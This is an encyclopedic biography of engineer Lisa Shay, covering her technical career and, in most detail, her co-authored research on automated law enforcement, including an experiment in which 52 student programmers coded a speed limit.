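# Lisa Shay: West Point electrical engineer and writer on automated law enforcement

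## Education and engineering career, 1989 to 2026

Lisa A. Shay is an American electrical engineer and retired US Army colonel. She directed the electrical engineering program at the US Military Academy at West Point. In September 2019 she became Associate Dean for Educational Innovation at the engineering school of The Cooper Union, a college in New York City. Between 2012 and 2016 she published several papers on automated law enforcement with Gregory Conti, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Dominic Larkin.

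In automated law enforcement, a computer system uses unattended sensors to decide that an offence has occurred or is about to, and then responds, for example with a warning or a ticket. A familiar example is a roadside camera that measures a car's speed and triggers a fine. Debate over such systems tends to focus on the legal questions of privacy, due process and police discretion. Engineers have other worries, because sensors misread, networks drop messages, and programmers have to give the machine a number where a statute may offer only a word like "reasonable". Shay had been publishing on networks and electronics for more than a decade when the first enforcement papers appeared, and she had written about government control of information well before that.

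### Degrees and an early article on secrecy

Shay earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at West Point in 1989, a master's in engineering at Cambridge in 1996 and a doctorate in electrical engineering at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in 2002, according to Rensselaer's profile, *Col. Lisa A. Shay*. She attended Cambridge as a Marshall Scholar, on a British government award for American graduates. Her Cooper Union faculty page, *Lisa A. Shay*, also lists a master's in national security and strategic studies from the Naval War College and one in pastoral studies from Fordham University. She holds a professional engineer's licence in Virginia.

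*The great debate over unclassified information* (Shay, 1989) is her first listed publication and dates from the year she left West Point as a student. The ten-page article, published in a journal on professional communication, examines the conflict between controlling the spread of scientific and technical data and keeping that data open to peer review. It concerns material that the government had not formally made secret but might still want to keep from foreign rivals. A restriction that keeps a result from a rival can also keep it from a colleague who would have found a mistake in it. Shay explained the reasons for controls, described the policies of the federal government and some foreign governments, weighed the arguments on each side, and made recommendations for the administration of the day. An index entry places the article's author at Lowell University in Massachusetts, but Shay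 includes the article in her own list of publications.

The dispute was ongoing in Washington. Agres reported in *Fight Looms Over Control Of U.S. Data* that the Reagan administration had decided against creating a new category of "sensitive but unclassified" information, but that the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, had continued to set information policy anyway. Shay was therefore writing about a government power with a reasonable purpose and uncertain limits. Her papers on automated enforcement, more than twenty years later, deal with another such power. The 1989 article is good evidence of an early interest in policy, though it would be a stretch to infer that she already held her later position.

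### Networks, lasers and cars

Shay's early technical work was on wireless ad hoc networks, in which devices relay messages for one another without a fixed base station. Armies want such networks because a moving unit cannot count on having a base station nearby. In 2001 she co-wrote a military communications conference paper on the ACTCOMM project, which applied ad hoc routing to military needs. In 2003 Shay and Vastola published a book chapter in *Technology-Independent Link Sensing in Wireless Ad-Hoc Networks*.

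The chapter considers a device with several radios, such as Bluetooth for distances under ten metres, Wi-Fi, and cellular. Each radio has its own way of showing whether its link is working. Shay and Vastola argued for a single method of judging the state of any link, so that the user or the operating system could compare the links and pick the best. They also wanted the method to predict failures, so that the device could move a conversation to another radio without a break. If only one link was usable, the device could warn the other end that it was about to drop out, or the user could walk to a spot with better reception.

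From 2008 to 2010 Shay presented a paper each year on simulations of photonic-crystal vertical-cavity surface-emitting lasers, all with Gregory Kilby and the first two also with Kirk Ingold. These very small lasers are made of layered semiconductor and shine straight up from the face of the chip instead of out of the edge. The photonic crystal is a regular pattern of holes in that face with one hole left out, and the light gathers at the gap. With a suitable pattern, the laser emits in a single mode, producing one spot of light where an ordinary design might produce several overlapping ones.

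In the 2009 paper, Shay and her co-authors studied how deep the holes should be, using a standard numerical method called finite-difference time-domain simulation. The program divides the laser into a three-dimensional grid and, in tiny time steps, calculates the electric and magnetic fields at each point from nearby values a moment earlier. Engineers can therefore test different depths without etching a chip. Hole depth does matter. *Photonic Crystal VCSEL simulations*, a technical guide from the software company Ansys, applies the same method to a laser of this family at three depths and shows single-mode light with holes at 60 percent depth. James Raftery, also of West Point, co-authored *Single Mode Photonic Crystal Vertical Cavity Surface Emitting Lasers* (2012), a review of the field by Choquette, Siriani and colleagues.

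By 2016 she had turned to car security. At a conference in Orlando that October, she and S. Abbott-McCune presented two papers, one on techniques for hacking and simulating a car's internal network and one on stopping intruders on it. A high-end car may contain up to 100 small computers, most of which exchange messages over a shared line called the controller area network, or CAN bus. Olufowobi, Hounsinou and Bloom explained in *Controller Area Network Intrusion Prevention System Leveraging Fault Recovery* (2019) that the bus's designers assumed a closed system and built in no way to verify who is sending. Each message carries an identifying number and goes unencrypted to every computer. Someone who gets onto the bus, through the diagnostic port or a wireless connection, can send commands in another computer's name.

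Abbott-McCune and Shay proposed having each computer check for forgeries of its own messages. The computer compares the opening of every message on the line with a pattern programmed into it. If they match while it is not transmitting, the message must have come from somewhere else, and the computer alerts a detector. Another device on each segment of the network checks identifying numbers and flags any that are not valid. Olufowobi and colleagues granted that such methods could in principle distinguish true messages from false ones perfectly, as long as the attacker has not taken over the genuine sender. But they objected to the cost, since the carmaker would have to modify computers throughout the vehicle.

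Abbott-McCune and Shay described the response to an attack in much less detail than the detection. They suggested that the detector might send a burst of signals to force errors on the attacker until the attacker shut down. This would use a safety feature of the network, in which each unit adds eight to an error count for every failed transmission and disconnects when the count passes 255, so 32 failures in a row are enough. But the 2016 paper gave no details of the mechanism and no test of it, and Olufowobi and colleagues objected that such a burst breaks the network's specification and could have side effects on the rest of the car. Their own version uses the standard error messages instead, and it forced the offending unit off in about six milliseconds in a trial on a vehicle's network.

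One can read that paper as describing a small system of automated enforcement, with unattended monitors, a rule and a penalty. But unlike most traffic laws, this rule is one a machine can check exactly, because the unit either sent the message or did not.

Shay's last technical subject in uniform was electric power. In June 2017 she and N. Barry completed an energy analysis of Garoua, an Army site in Cameroon, for US Army Africa, and in 2018 they published an article on military microgrids in the Army's magazine for engineers. The US Department of Energy, as quoted by the Air Force Civil Engineer Center (AFCEC), defines a microgrid as a group of power sources and users with clear electrical boundaries that operates as one unit, either connected to the public grid or cut off from it. A base with a microgrid can still have power when the public supply fails. But AFCEC notes that a microgrid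 can cost more to run and maintain, and that soldiers or airmen need training to operate it in an emergency, even where an outside company owns it.

### Teaching at West Point

Shay also wrote often about how to teach engineers and how to assess whether the teaching worked. A speaker biography from her years as an assistant professor, InfoconDB's *Lisa Shay*, lists sensor systems and their effects on privacy and freedom as her research interests, but her job was teaching, and her responsibilities grew. As director of the electrical engineering program, she supervised 10 military and civilian faculty, who taught 30 courses to more than 500 cadets a year. According to Cooper Union, she was also responsible for 14 laboratories with more than $10 million of equipment and chaired a committee that managed laboratory equipment across ten academic departments. The directorship was her final Army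 post, and she retired as a colonel in April 2019 after 30 years.

Much of Shay's writing on education deals with assessment. The standing of American engineering degrees depends on accreditation by ABET, which expects programs to state what their graduates should be able to do and to produce evidence that they can. Collecting that evidence takes teachers' time. In 2002 Shay wrote about preparing several programs for a joint ABET review, in 2004 about assessment at West Point, and in 2007 about how to assess the assessment process. In 2008 she and three colleagues from electrical engineering and computer science published a journal article on how to make a working assessment process take less effort. She was therefore not opposed to efficiency in general when she co-wrote a 2015 article in favour of keeping law enforcement partly inefficient.

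She has also been a program evaluator for ABET since 2013, and from 2018 to 2023 she sat on the accreditation committee of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, the profession's main society.

Shay's other recurring subject was capstone design, in which final-year students work in a team on one large project. The hard part of teaching it is often everything other than the engineering. In June 2019, just after her retirement, Shay and two colleagues presented two papers on the subject. One was about reflection and metacognition, which means getting students to notice how they learn and work. The other was about who should do what when a project involves faculty from several disciplines and stakeholders from outside the academy.

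### Barry Shoop and Cooper Union

Shay wrote several papers with Barry Shoop, an Army officer and electrical engineer. Their first, published in 2005 with George Nowak, was about planning a degree so that later courses reinforce ideas from earlier ones. Shoop also co-wrote the 2008 assessment article and, in 2018, two papers with undergraduates, one on what an organisation needs to innovate and one on using graphics processors as general-purpose computers. According to The Org's *Barry L. Shoop*, he directed West Point's Photonics Research Center and its electrical engineering program, a post Shay also held, before he became head of the department.

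Barry L. Shoop retired as a brigadier general and became dean of Cooper Union's Albert Nerken School of Engineering in New York in January 2019. Cooper Union had announced his appointment, which followed a national search, in *Dr. Barry L. Shoop Named New Engineering Dean* (2018). Shay joined the school as associate dean in September 2019.

Her duties there cover the graduate program, international exchanges, and professional development for students and faculty. She advises on accreditation and, since 2020, has chaired the institutional review board, the committee that vets research on human subjects. The accreditation work led to ABET's renewal of all four of the school's engineering programs in August 2025. Shoop reported the renewal in his newsletter, collected in Cooper Union's *Engineering Notebook* (2026).

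The exchange programs led to Shay's most recent engineering papers. In the summer of 2022, Cooper Union students worked at the Barbara Ford Peacebuilding Center in Guatemala, and in October 2023 their designs were presented at a humanitarian technology conference at Villanova University, near Philadelphia. According to Cooper Union's *Cooper Engineering Students Present at the IEEE Global Humanitarian Technology Conference*, Azra Rangwala and Jacob Krebs presented their own work, and Shay presented for a third student, Ryan Chung. Rangwala had used measurements of available sunlight to design solar power systems for seamstresses. Krebs's paper was about saving water and collecting rain, and Chung had run experiments on cutting the electricity bill for incubating chickens. Shay co-wrote all three papers. A fourth, written with A. Sharma, followed in October 2024 and was about harvesting rainwater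 and irrigating crops automatically with an off-grid system.

Cooper Union's *Senior Leadership Team* (2025) lists Shay as associate dean and professor of electrical engineering as of September 2025, and her faculty page lists the same titles. Shoop, the dean, had planned to retire in the summer of 2026, but the school's offer to its leading candidate to replace him fell through, and he agreed to stay one more year. Cooper Union had a new search committee working in October 2026.

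## The first papers on surveillance and automated enforcement, 2012 to 2014

Shay presented her first papers on automated surveillance and enforcement, all co-written, in 2012, while she was teaching at West Point. In July 2012 she joined Hartzog and Gregory Conti for *Life Inside a Skinner Box*, a talk at the hacker convention DEF CON. Conti worked in her department and directed West Point's Cyber Research Center. According to the convention programme, he had written two books and more than 40 articles and papers on subjects such as online privacy and cyber warfare.

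Woodrow Hartzog, the lawyer in the group, taught at Samford University's law school in Alabama. He had been a trademark attorney for the US government and a clerk at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, and his doctorate was in mass communication. John Nelson taught English and philosophy at West Point. Dominic Larkin, also at West Point, co-wrote the group's two 2012 papers but none of its later studies. These were unusual backgrounds for work on sensors, and by 2015 the group was referring to Plato as well as red-light cameras.

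All five wrote *Confronting Automated Law Enforcement* (Shay, Conti and colleagues, 2012) and presented it at the first We Robot, a conference on robots and the law held at the University of Miami on 21 and 22 April 2012. The organisers wanted people who design and build robots to talk to people who shape the rules for them. In a newspaper preview, Miami New Times' *We Robot 2012 Conference at UM Plans for Violent Machine Uprising*, the law professor Michael Froomkin, who chaired the programme, imagined a war veteran with a mechanical leg controlled by thought. The veteran thinks about kicking an annoying person, and the leg does it. Froomkin said no legal framework existed for deciding who was to blame.

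Shay and her co-authors wrote about machines that accuse people of doing wrong, while in Froomkin's example the machine itself does wrong. Their paper later became chapter 10 of *Robot Law* (2016), which Froomkin edited with Ryan Calo and Ian Kerr.

### Enforcement in three stages

The group treated law enforcement as a process with separate parts, any of which a machine could take over. In a talk that shared its title with the paper *Confronting Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog described the parts as surveillance, analysis and enforcement in an "iterative feedback loop". Hartzog, Conti and colleagues revised this model in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) and called the last stage "action".

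Their model has three parties. The subject is the person being watched, who may or may not break the law. Police and other agencies watch, investigate and enforce, and in some cases a court decides guilt and sets the punishment.

Surveillance covers anything that brings a possible offence to light, from a victim's report to a radar gun. Shay and her co-authors had earlier identified location, time, tracking, velocity and identification as things that automated surveillance could cover. The surveillance stage ends when a person or a machine concludes that an offence may have occurred and passes on the evidence. Analysis runs from identifying a suspect to the verdict and sentence, including any trial. Action means carrying out the sentence, for example by delivering a ticket, monitoring someone on probation with a GPS bracelet, or sending them to prison.

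The loop closes when warnings and notices go back to the subject and the agency. A driver who gets a ticket may brake earlier next time, and police who see fewer tickets from one junction may move the camera to another. The delay matters because a sign that flashes a driver's speed can slow the car at once, but a ticket sent by post may arrive after the driver has run the same light several more times.

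A red-light camera system can complete all three stages with almost no human involvement. As Hartzog and colleagues described it, surveillance begins when a car triggers the sensor by entering the junction on red, though many systems allow a grace period of one or two tenths of a second. The camera photographs the car as it enters and again in the middle of the junction, and the system records the date, time and speed. In the analysis stage, the system reads the number plate and looks up the registered owner's address. In the action stage, it prints and mails a ticket. The only human involvement may be an official's quick check of the evidence for errors.

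The grace period is a small legal decision, made in advance, to forgive drivers who break the letter of the law by entering a tenth of a second late. In the general model, analysis can include an investigation, a decision about whether to prosecute and a trial, but here it is mostly a database lookup to find the car's owner, who may not have been driving. Some places deal with this by changing the law to make the owner liable whoever was driving.

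Most enforcement is less automated than this. With a handheld speed gun, for example, the machine takes one measurement and an officer does nearly everything else. Hartzog and colleagues suggested grading enforcement systems much as engineers grade self-driving cars, from no automation to full automation. The grade could depend on whether people watch, analyse the data or review the decisions, whether they are physically present, and how much their involvement slows the machine.

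Automating one stage also creates pressure to automate the next. Cameras can produce far more evidence than a police department has staff to review, which is a reason to automate the analysis. If the analysis then flags thousands of offences, the department has to ignore most of them or automate the penalties too. Hartzog and colleagues raised this as a series of questions, but it is one of the most useful points in the three-stage model. A city that buys a few cameras with only surveillance in mind may find a year later that it also has to decide how to judge and punish.

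### What can go wrong

In 2015 Hartzog and colleagues listed the problems that the group's earlier papers had identified: inaccuracy, bias, lack of due process, loss of privacy, inflexibility, over-enforcement and abuse. They traced many of these to the reduction in the labour, money and time needed to watch, judge and punish someone. Automation can reduce all three to almost nothing per case, so governments are likely to enforce the law much more.

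This is easy to see with inaccuracy. Suppose an officer writes 20 tickets a day and gets one in a hundred wrong, which is about one wrong ticket a week. A camera network with the same error rate that sends out 2,000 tickets a day gets 20 wrong every day.

Each of those drivers then has to get the ticket cancelled. Shay and her coauthors worried about due process partly because of the time this takes. A computer handles the government's side of the dispute, while drivers have to give up evenings and take days off work. A right of appeal is worth less if that time is worth more than the fine. They compared the process to the telephone menus that companies put between customers and a human operator.

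Over-enforcement can occur even if the machine makes no mistakes. At DEF CON, Shay, Hartzog and Conti asked whether lawmakers had written laws with universal enforcement in mind, and often they cannot have. If police catch one speeding driver in a hundred, a $200 fine means that speeders pay an average of $2 per offence. With a camera that catches everyone, they pay $200 per offence, a hundred times as much, even though the legislature has not changed the statute.

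The talk's title refers to the laboratory box in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner rewarded or punished animals for what they did. The speakers' examples included a smart trash cart in Cleveland that could reveal recycling violations. They also pointed out that those who collect the data may gain money, as well as public safety, from punishing people. A city that keeps the fines has a reason to put its cameras where they will raise the most money, even if more people get hurt elsewhere.

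The case for worrying about bias is weaker. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledged that automation can reduce bias and abuses of discretion, because a machine treats the same input the same way every time. But someone still decides which neighbourhoods get cameras, and even a perfectly consistent camera will mostly catch the people who live near it.

Inflexibility is the hardest of these problems to fix with better engineering. In many legal systems, a driver who speeds to get a badly injured passenger to a hospital can plead necessity, which means that breaking the law was the only reasonable way to prevent a greater harm. An officer who stops the car can see the passenger and may well escort them to the emergency room. A speed camera records the car's speed and plate, neither of which is relevant to the defence.

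If a programmer added an exception for trips that end at a hospital, the system would have to track where every speeding car went, which would further reduce privacy. The exception would also excuse a surgeon who was late for work. Hartzog and colleagues noted that designers must settle all such questions of context before the program runs, and it seems hard to list every emergency. The system could instead send the ticket and let the driver explain later, but this helps only if someone with the power to cancel the ticket is willing to listen. The necessity defence shows that fully automating the analysis stage would remove part of the law itself, though the defence is too rare to show that cameras are a bad idea in general.

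None of this shows how common the harms are. The group began collecting evidence the following year, when it asked programmers to turn a speed limit into code. Robohub's *we robot conference 2 law as algorithm*, a report on that later study, described the 2012 paper as about the problems of taking humans out of the loop. That description is fair, but the authors did not reject automation. In his talk, Hartzog asked for safeguards that would limit the harm to the public and keep the benefits.

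### Everyday sensors

In October 2012 Shay and her West Point colleagues, without Hartzog, presented a paper in Boston on sensors in general, most of which have nothing to do with the police. *A framework for analysis of quotidian exposure in an instrumented world* (Shay, Conti and colleagues, 2012) examined what an ordinary person reveals to devices in everyday life. Shay gave her papers on car hacking at the same annual security conference four years later.

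While much of the debate about tracking was about the internet, Shay and colleagues concentrated on physical sensors that people carry, have in their homes and communities, and pass when they travel. They offered a model of systems that target humans and a framework for sorting the sensors, analysing each one's threat to privacy and developing countermeasures. They applied the framework to the life of an ordinary citizen in a detailed case study.

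They accepted that the motives for installing sensors were often reasonable, such as security or profit, and that some people freely invited tracking or accepted it in return for a discount. But people frequently did not know that anyone was collecting data on them. Consent is also a weak protection when data from different sensors can be combined. A person may agree to use a loyalty card and an electronic toll tag, but someone who combines those records with a few camera images can reconstruct a day that the person never agreed to reveal.

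The framework also widens the surveillance stage of the enforcement model. Hartzog and colleagues later noted that smart homes, private security cameras and mobile devices could supply significant evidence, though police might need a judge's approval to get it.

Steven Cherry interviewed Shay on the subject, without her co-authors, on 12 December 2012 for *Techwise Conversations*, a series from the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Cooper Union lists the interview under the title "License Plates, Cameras, and Our Vanishing Privacy". Plate readers show how the two 2012 papers overlap, because the same camera can help issue a ticket and record where a law-abiding driver has been.

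### Ways of resisting surveillance

*Beyond sunglasses and spray paint* (Shay, Conti and Hartzog, 2013), presented in Toronto that June, classifies countermeasures, the actions people take in response to a perceived threat from automated surveillance or enforcement. It was meant to cover much more than tricks against a single camera, such as hiding part of the face with sunglasses or spraying paint on the lens. Scholars had begun to study countermeasures as a subject of their own, and Shay and her colleagues thought the field lacked a classification that would help people analyse existing countermeasures critically and develop new ones systematically. They illustrated theirs with examples that had worked in practice.

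In the 2015 article, which cites this taxonomy, Hartzog and colleagues described two broad kinds of countermeasure: technical ones, which interfere with the system's ability to sense, transmit, store or process information, and policy ones, which attack the legal authority to run it. The camera is only one possible target, because the system is also useless if the network that carries its pictures fails or a court rules that the police may not look at them.

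The two kinds also differ in whom they protect. Hiding from a camera usually protects only the person who hides, and may be illegal, while a change of policy protects everyone, including people who don't know the camera exists. In Arlington, Texas, activists collected more than 11,000 signatures to put red-light cameras on the ballot, and 59 percent of voters supported a ban. Spray-painting a camera takes far less work, but the city can undo it by cleaning the lens. Hartzog and colleagues later treated countermeasures as one source of useful inefficiency in enforcement.

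### Privacy and security

In *Deconstructing the Relationship Between Privacy and Security*, Conti, Shay and Hartzog (2014) described a common fallacy that treats privacy and security as opposite ends of a single line, so that any loss of one must bring a gain in the other. Officials who defend surveillance often say that the public must give up some privacy to be safe. As an example of the fallacy, the paper cited New York's police commissioner, Ray Kelly, who said shortly after the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 that he was a major proponent of cameras and that the privacy issue had been "taken off the table".

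The authors drew two lines instead. In their three-page article, which Technology and Society (2017) later published online, one axis shows whether a measure helps or harms security and the other whether it helps or harms privacy, both from a private citizen's point of view. This gives four kinds of measure:

| The authors' label | Security | Privacy | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security theater | No real gain | Worse | Checkpoint guards who wave pizza deliverymen through |
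| Show me your papers | Better | Worse | A licence that verifies identity before some online activities |
| I know my rights | Worse | Better | A Supreme Court ruling that constrains GPS tracking of cars |
| Win-win | Better | Better | Encryption of financial data sent over the internet |

The chart is most useful for its top row. When privacy and security sit on a single line, a measure that invades privacy seems to add safety, and an official can defend it without showing that it works. With two axes, the official has to show the gain in security separately. The authors marked part of the chart as a zone where a trade-off might be reasonable, but they wanted officials to look for win-win measures first and to bring in privacy experts and users early in the design. They also suggested that governments pay for public audits of widely used security software and help researchers report flaws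 to companies that might otherwise ignore or sue them.

Some of their placements are debatable. They counted an employer's use of a proxy to check staff internet traffic, even when encrypted, for intruders as broadly win-win. They granted that this involves some compromise, but an employee whose private messages pass through the proxy might call it "show me your papers". The GPS case, *United States v. Jones*, also fits "worse security" awkwardly. The court held that the tracking was a search under the Fourth Amendment, and police can still track a suspect's car if they get a warrant.

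Applying the chart to automated enforcement raises a larger difficulty. The authors' best win-win examples, such as encryption, protect information from outsiders, so security and privacy are nearly the same thing. An enforcement camera provides security by collecting information about people, so the two aims conflict. Good design can reduce the conflict. A red-light camera that photographs only cars entering on red intrudes much less than one that records every plate. It catches just as many people running the light, but it still has to identify them.

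## The experiment with 52 programmers and a speed limit, 2013

For their next paper, Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and Conti asked 52 programmers to write software that issues speeding tickets, and gave them all the same record of one commute. Some programs issued no tickets, while a program could issue as many as one for every reading above the limit. The paper, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), later became chapter 11 of *Robot Law*, with Shay as first author. Conti and Hartzog presented it on 8 April 2013 at the second We Robot conference, at Stanford Law School.

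The group picked a speed limit because the rule is simple, according to Rebecca Beyer's *Can We Harness AI?* (2023), an article for Boston University's law school, where Hartzog had become a professor. A driver is either above 55 miles per hour or not. If programmers could not agree on how to enforce that rule, they were unlikely to agree on how to enforce laws that depend on intent or circumstances.

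### The data and the instructions

The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They had no training in law, and each worked alone. The speed data came from the on-board computer of a commuter's late-model Toyota Prius during a 66-minute drive. The researchers entered the speed limits by hand, basing them on realistic values. The students had two weeks to write a program that would compare the speeds with the limits, decide whether the driver had broken the law and issue mock tickets. In the group's three-stage model, the car's computer had already done the surveillance, and the students were automating the analysis.

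One group of students was told to implement "the letter of the law" and another "the intent of the law". A third group received a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy, and the researchers also went through it aloud with the group.

That division is partly a reconstruction, because the sentence about the second group is garbled in the passage of the paper that Ars Technica quoted. It reads that the group "was asked given an additional" specification. Some words about the intent of the law have probably dropped out after "asked". If the sentence were correct as printed, two groups would have received the specification and there would be no intent group, but Beyer clearly describes one.

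### From 498 tickets to one

The driver rarely went over the limit, and never by more than 10 miles per hour. According to Beyer, the letter-of-the-law group issued 498 tickets for this drive and the intent-of-the-law group issued one. Each student wrote a separate program, so each figure is presumably an average or a typical result for the group. Across all 52 programs, the results ranged from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog.

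A driver who received 498 tickets would have gotten one about every eight seconds. If each carried a $200 fine, the commute would have cost nearly $100,000. A police officer who followed the same car the whole way might well have issued no tickets, since officers usually tolerate 5 or 10 miles per hour over the limit.

That tolerance is the easiest difference between the programs to understand. The car never went more than 10 miles per hour over the limit on this drive, so a program that ignored speeding up to that amount would have found no offences, while one with no tolerance would have flagged even the slightest speeding.

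The harder choice was how to count offences. An officer with a speed gun usually takes one reading and writes one ticket, so officers seldom have to decide how many offences ten minutes of speeding contains. The Prius supplied a continuous series of readings, so the students had to decide whether each reading above the limit was a separate offence or an unbroken series of them was one. They also had to decide whether speeding for longer made the offence worse.

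An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the limit is 55 and a car travels at 57 for exactly ten minutes while a sensor records its speed once a second. All 600 readings are slightly over the limit. A second driver does the same, except that the car slows to 55 for one reading halfway through.

| Illustrative rule | Tickets at a steady 57 mph | Tickets with one reading at 55 |
|---|---|---|
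| One for every reading over the limit | 600 | 599 |
| One for every unbroken stretch over the limit | 1 | 2 |
| One for every unbroken stretch of at least six minutes | 1 | 0 |
| One for every stretch more than 5 mph over the limit | 0 | 0 |

All four rules are easy to program, and a programmer could defend any of them as an interpretation of "do not exceed 55", but they have strange side effects. Issuing a ticket for every reading makes the penalty depend on the equipment. A sensor that takes two readings a second would double the number of tickets to 1,200 for the same driving. Issuing one per stretch of speeding removes that problem, but the driver who briefly slowed down gets an extra ticket. A minimum duration fixes this, but a driver can then speed all day without a ticket by touching the brake every five minutes.

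The real drive had a similar problem, because the Prius exceeded the speed limit on hilly roads even with its cruise control set exactly at the limit. A program that counted each stretch of speeding as a violation, with no tolerance, could therefore ticket a driver for each downhill section even though the driver had set the car to stay at the limit. Practical Ethics took this as a justification for a buffer zone, since a driver cannot control a car's speed that precisely.

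### What the authors concluded

Shay and her co-authors concluded that programmers who turn a law into code are making policy. They called the programmer's influence a human "filter" or "bias" in the drafting of the code. The finished code treats every driver alike, but it applies one programmer's guess to all of them. If that guess is bad, it affects every driver, whereas police officers differ slightly in what they count as speeding, and a driver may meet a more sensible one.

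They therefore wanted the legislature or the enforcement agency to write a software specification and test the resulting software rigorously. In their talk, Conti and Hartzog also proposed an organisation to set standards for automated enforcement, and said that the code should be open to examination. Kate Darling, who reported on the session for Robohub, noted that the results were also a warning against outsourcing. A contractor who counted individual speed readings instead of continuous stretches of speeding could multiply the fines by several hundred, and the city might mistake that choice for a technical detail.

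Open code would partly help with this. In the illustrative example, someone who read the program would quickly see how it counted offences. But most drivers cannot read code, and those who can would still need the data from their own trip to check a ticket. Publishing the specification in plain language would probably reach more people.

The speakers were also cautious about laws other than speeding. They doubted that a machine could determine whether a person was to blame, and pointed out that a high speed is not necessarily reckless. A system would also have to be sure who was driving. The people writing the code would have to consider how changes in enforcement might affect traffic flow.

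Harry Surden, the legal scholar who moderated the session, pointed out that some law already runs as software. The tax program TurboTax contains many judgments about what tax law means, and the Internal Revenue Service has accepted them more or less without question. After someone in the audience brought up YouTube's automatic copyright notices, which can take down legal videos, Surden concluded that in law enforcement, too, appealing a notice should be as easy as issuing one.

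After the experiment, the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. They said no, though Darling recorded one exception, a student who would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

It is easy to read too much into the students' nearly unanimous refusal. People who sometimes speed have a reason to prefer that nobody catches them, even if the system is fair. The students may also have distrusted their own code, which they had written in two weeks as an assignment. But some of the programs issued few tickets or none, which suggests that at least some students objected to constant monitoring itself or worried about how their program would behave on a different drive.

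### Flawed machines or an incomplete rule

Some readers thought the findings were too obvious to need an experiment. Weird Things' *why shouldn't robots write you a speeding ticket?* (2013), a blog post from that week, called it "seemingly obvious" that machines give no leeway to anyone over the limit and miss nuances that an officer would notice. But the experiment contradicts the claim about leeway, because the students who coded the intent of the law produced a machine that let almost every violation go. A programmer can add this simple kind of leniency with one line of code, but needs to know how much of it the law allows.

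The researchers told one group to be strict and the other to follow the law's purpose, so different totals were to be expected, and the contrast between 498 tickets and one is less informative than it looks. It is more interesting that even "the letter of the law" left room for interpretation, since a statute that forbids driving above 55 does not specify whether 300 readings in a row are 300 offences or one. The full range, from no tickets to one per reading, covers all 52 programs, so it reflects both the different instructions and disagreement among students who had the same ones.

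The programmers were students with a deadline, and they had to guess how to count offences. An experienced engineer with a paying client would probably have asked before writing anything, and a company would have shown a draft to the police. The results are therefore a poor estimate of how much finished commercial systems would differ, but they are better evidence of what happens when nobody with authority answers a programmer's questions.

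A single drive is enough to show that a rule leaves room for disagreement, but it cannot show how often people would disagree. This drive was also unusually likely to produce different results, because the driver kept so close to the limit. If the Prius had gone through a town at 90 miles per hour, a tolerance of 5 or 10 would have made no difference, and the programs would have differed only in how many tickets they issued.

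The study also compared programmers only with one another. No police officers received the same data, so it cannot show that people enforce speed limits more consistently than software does, and they may well be less consistent. People in the audience at Stanford asked whether human error, bias and corruption were better or worse than a system with no room for judgment, which the experiment did not test. The experiment does suggest one advantage of software, because anyone can run 52 programs on the same drive and see exactly where they differ, which nobody can do with 52 officers.

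Most of the disagreement about counting seems to come from an incomplete rule, which a legislature could fix. A rule such as "speeding without a break of at least one minute is a single offence" would have made many of the programs' counts agree. Shay and her co-authors partly accepted this, since they recommended a specification. But whoever writes that rule decides something the law left open, and drivers should be able to find out who decided it and why.

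The paper's broader argument is that human judges and officials bring empathy to a system that could otherwise slide into "compassionless indifference". The experiment offers little support for this, because the data contained speeds and limits but not drivers' reasons for speeding. No student had to decide, for example, whether to excuse a driver with a bleeding passenger. Practical Ethics drew a useful distinction between an algorithm that gets the facts wrong and one that gets them right in a case where discretion might still be better.

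The same post discussed what the result means for strict liability, under which a person is guilty of an offence such as speeding whatever they knew or intended. It went further than the question from the DEF CON talk and raised the possibility that legislators had even hoped some offenders would escape. If so, the best rule for minor offences might be what the post called "strict-ish liability". This is a plausible account of how traffic law works, but code written by students cannot confirm what legislators wanted.

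The counting problem also depends on continuous monitoring. A fixed speed camera normally measures a passing car once, so whoever programs it has to set a tolerance but rarely has to decide where one offence ends and the next begins. Such cameras are common and appear to save lives. *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026) cites research in which they cut crashes causing death or injury by as much as 47 percent on major urban roads. It also describes a "kangaroo effect", in which drivers slow down for the camera and speed up again after it. Monitoring the whole trip, as the Prius did, would prevent this, so there is a good safety reason to want the kind of system that the students found so hard to specify.

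### Lawyers, umpires and legal code

If programmers make mistakes because they do not know the law, one remedy is to pair them with someone who does. Escher, Bilik and colleagues tested this in *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), using part of the US bankruptcy code. They asked 15 teams to build a tool that would take a user's circumstances and show how the law applied. Five teams were a single computer scientist, four were pairs of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The researchers recorded more than 100 hours of screens, conversations and code, so they could see mistakes as they were made, whereas earlier auditors had to guess at the cause.

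Even the teams that included law students mostly built tools that gave incorrect legal advice and made the law seem stricter than it is. The partners had trouble communicating because they had learned to reason differently. The computer scientists tended to look for a fixed set of rules to follow, while the law students had learned to weigh a rule against its purpose and consequences. The participants did not notice the errors in their tools, and the computer scientists in particular trusted them too much.

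Shay and her co-authors had no official count of correct tickets for the speeding data, so they could observe only disagreement, whereas Escher and colleagues could say that a tool was wrong because bankruptcy law has an established meaning. The bankruptcy passage they chose also mixed clear provisions with vague ones, which made the task harder than coding a speed limit. Six mixed teams is a small number, and experienced bankruptcy lawyers might have done better than students. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that including a lawyer on the team is enough to prevent errors.

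It also makes the West Point students look less unusual. Escher and colleagues noted that many real legal tools come from developers with short deadlines and no training across law and programming, and that government contractors often leave testing out of their proposals to lower their bids. A benefits system in Colorado asked food assistance applicants whether they were "beggars", a word that appeared nowhere in the law or official guidance. Testing by someone who knew the rules should have caught the error.

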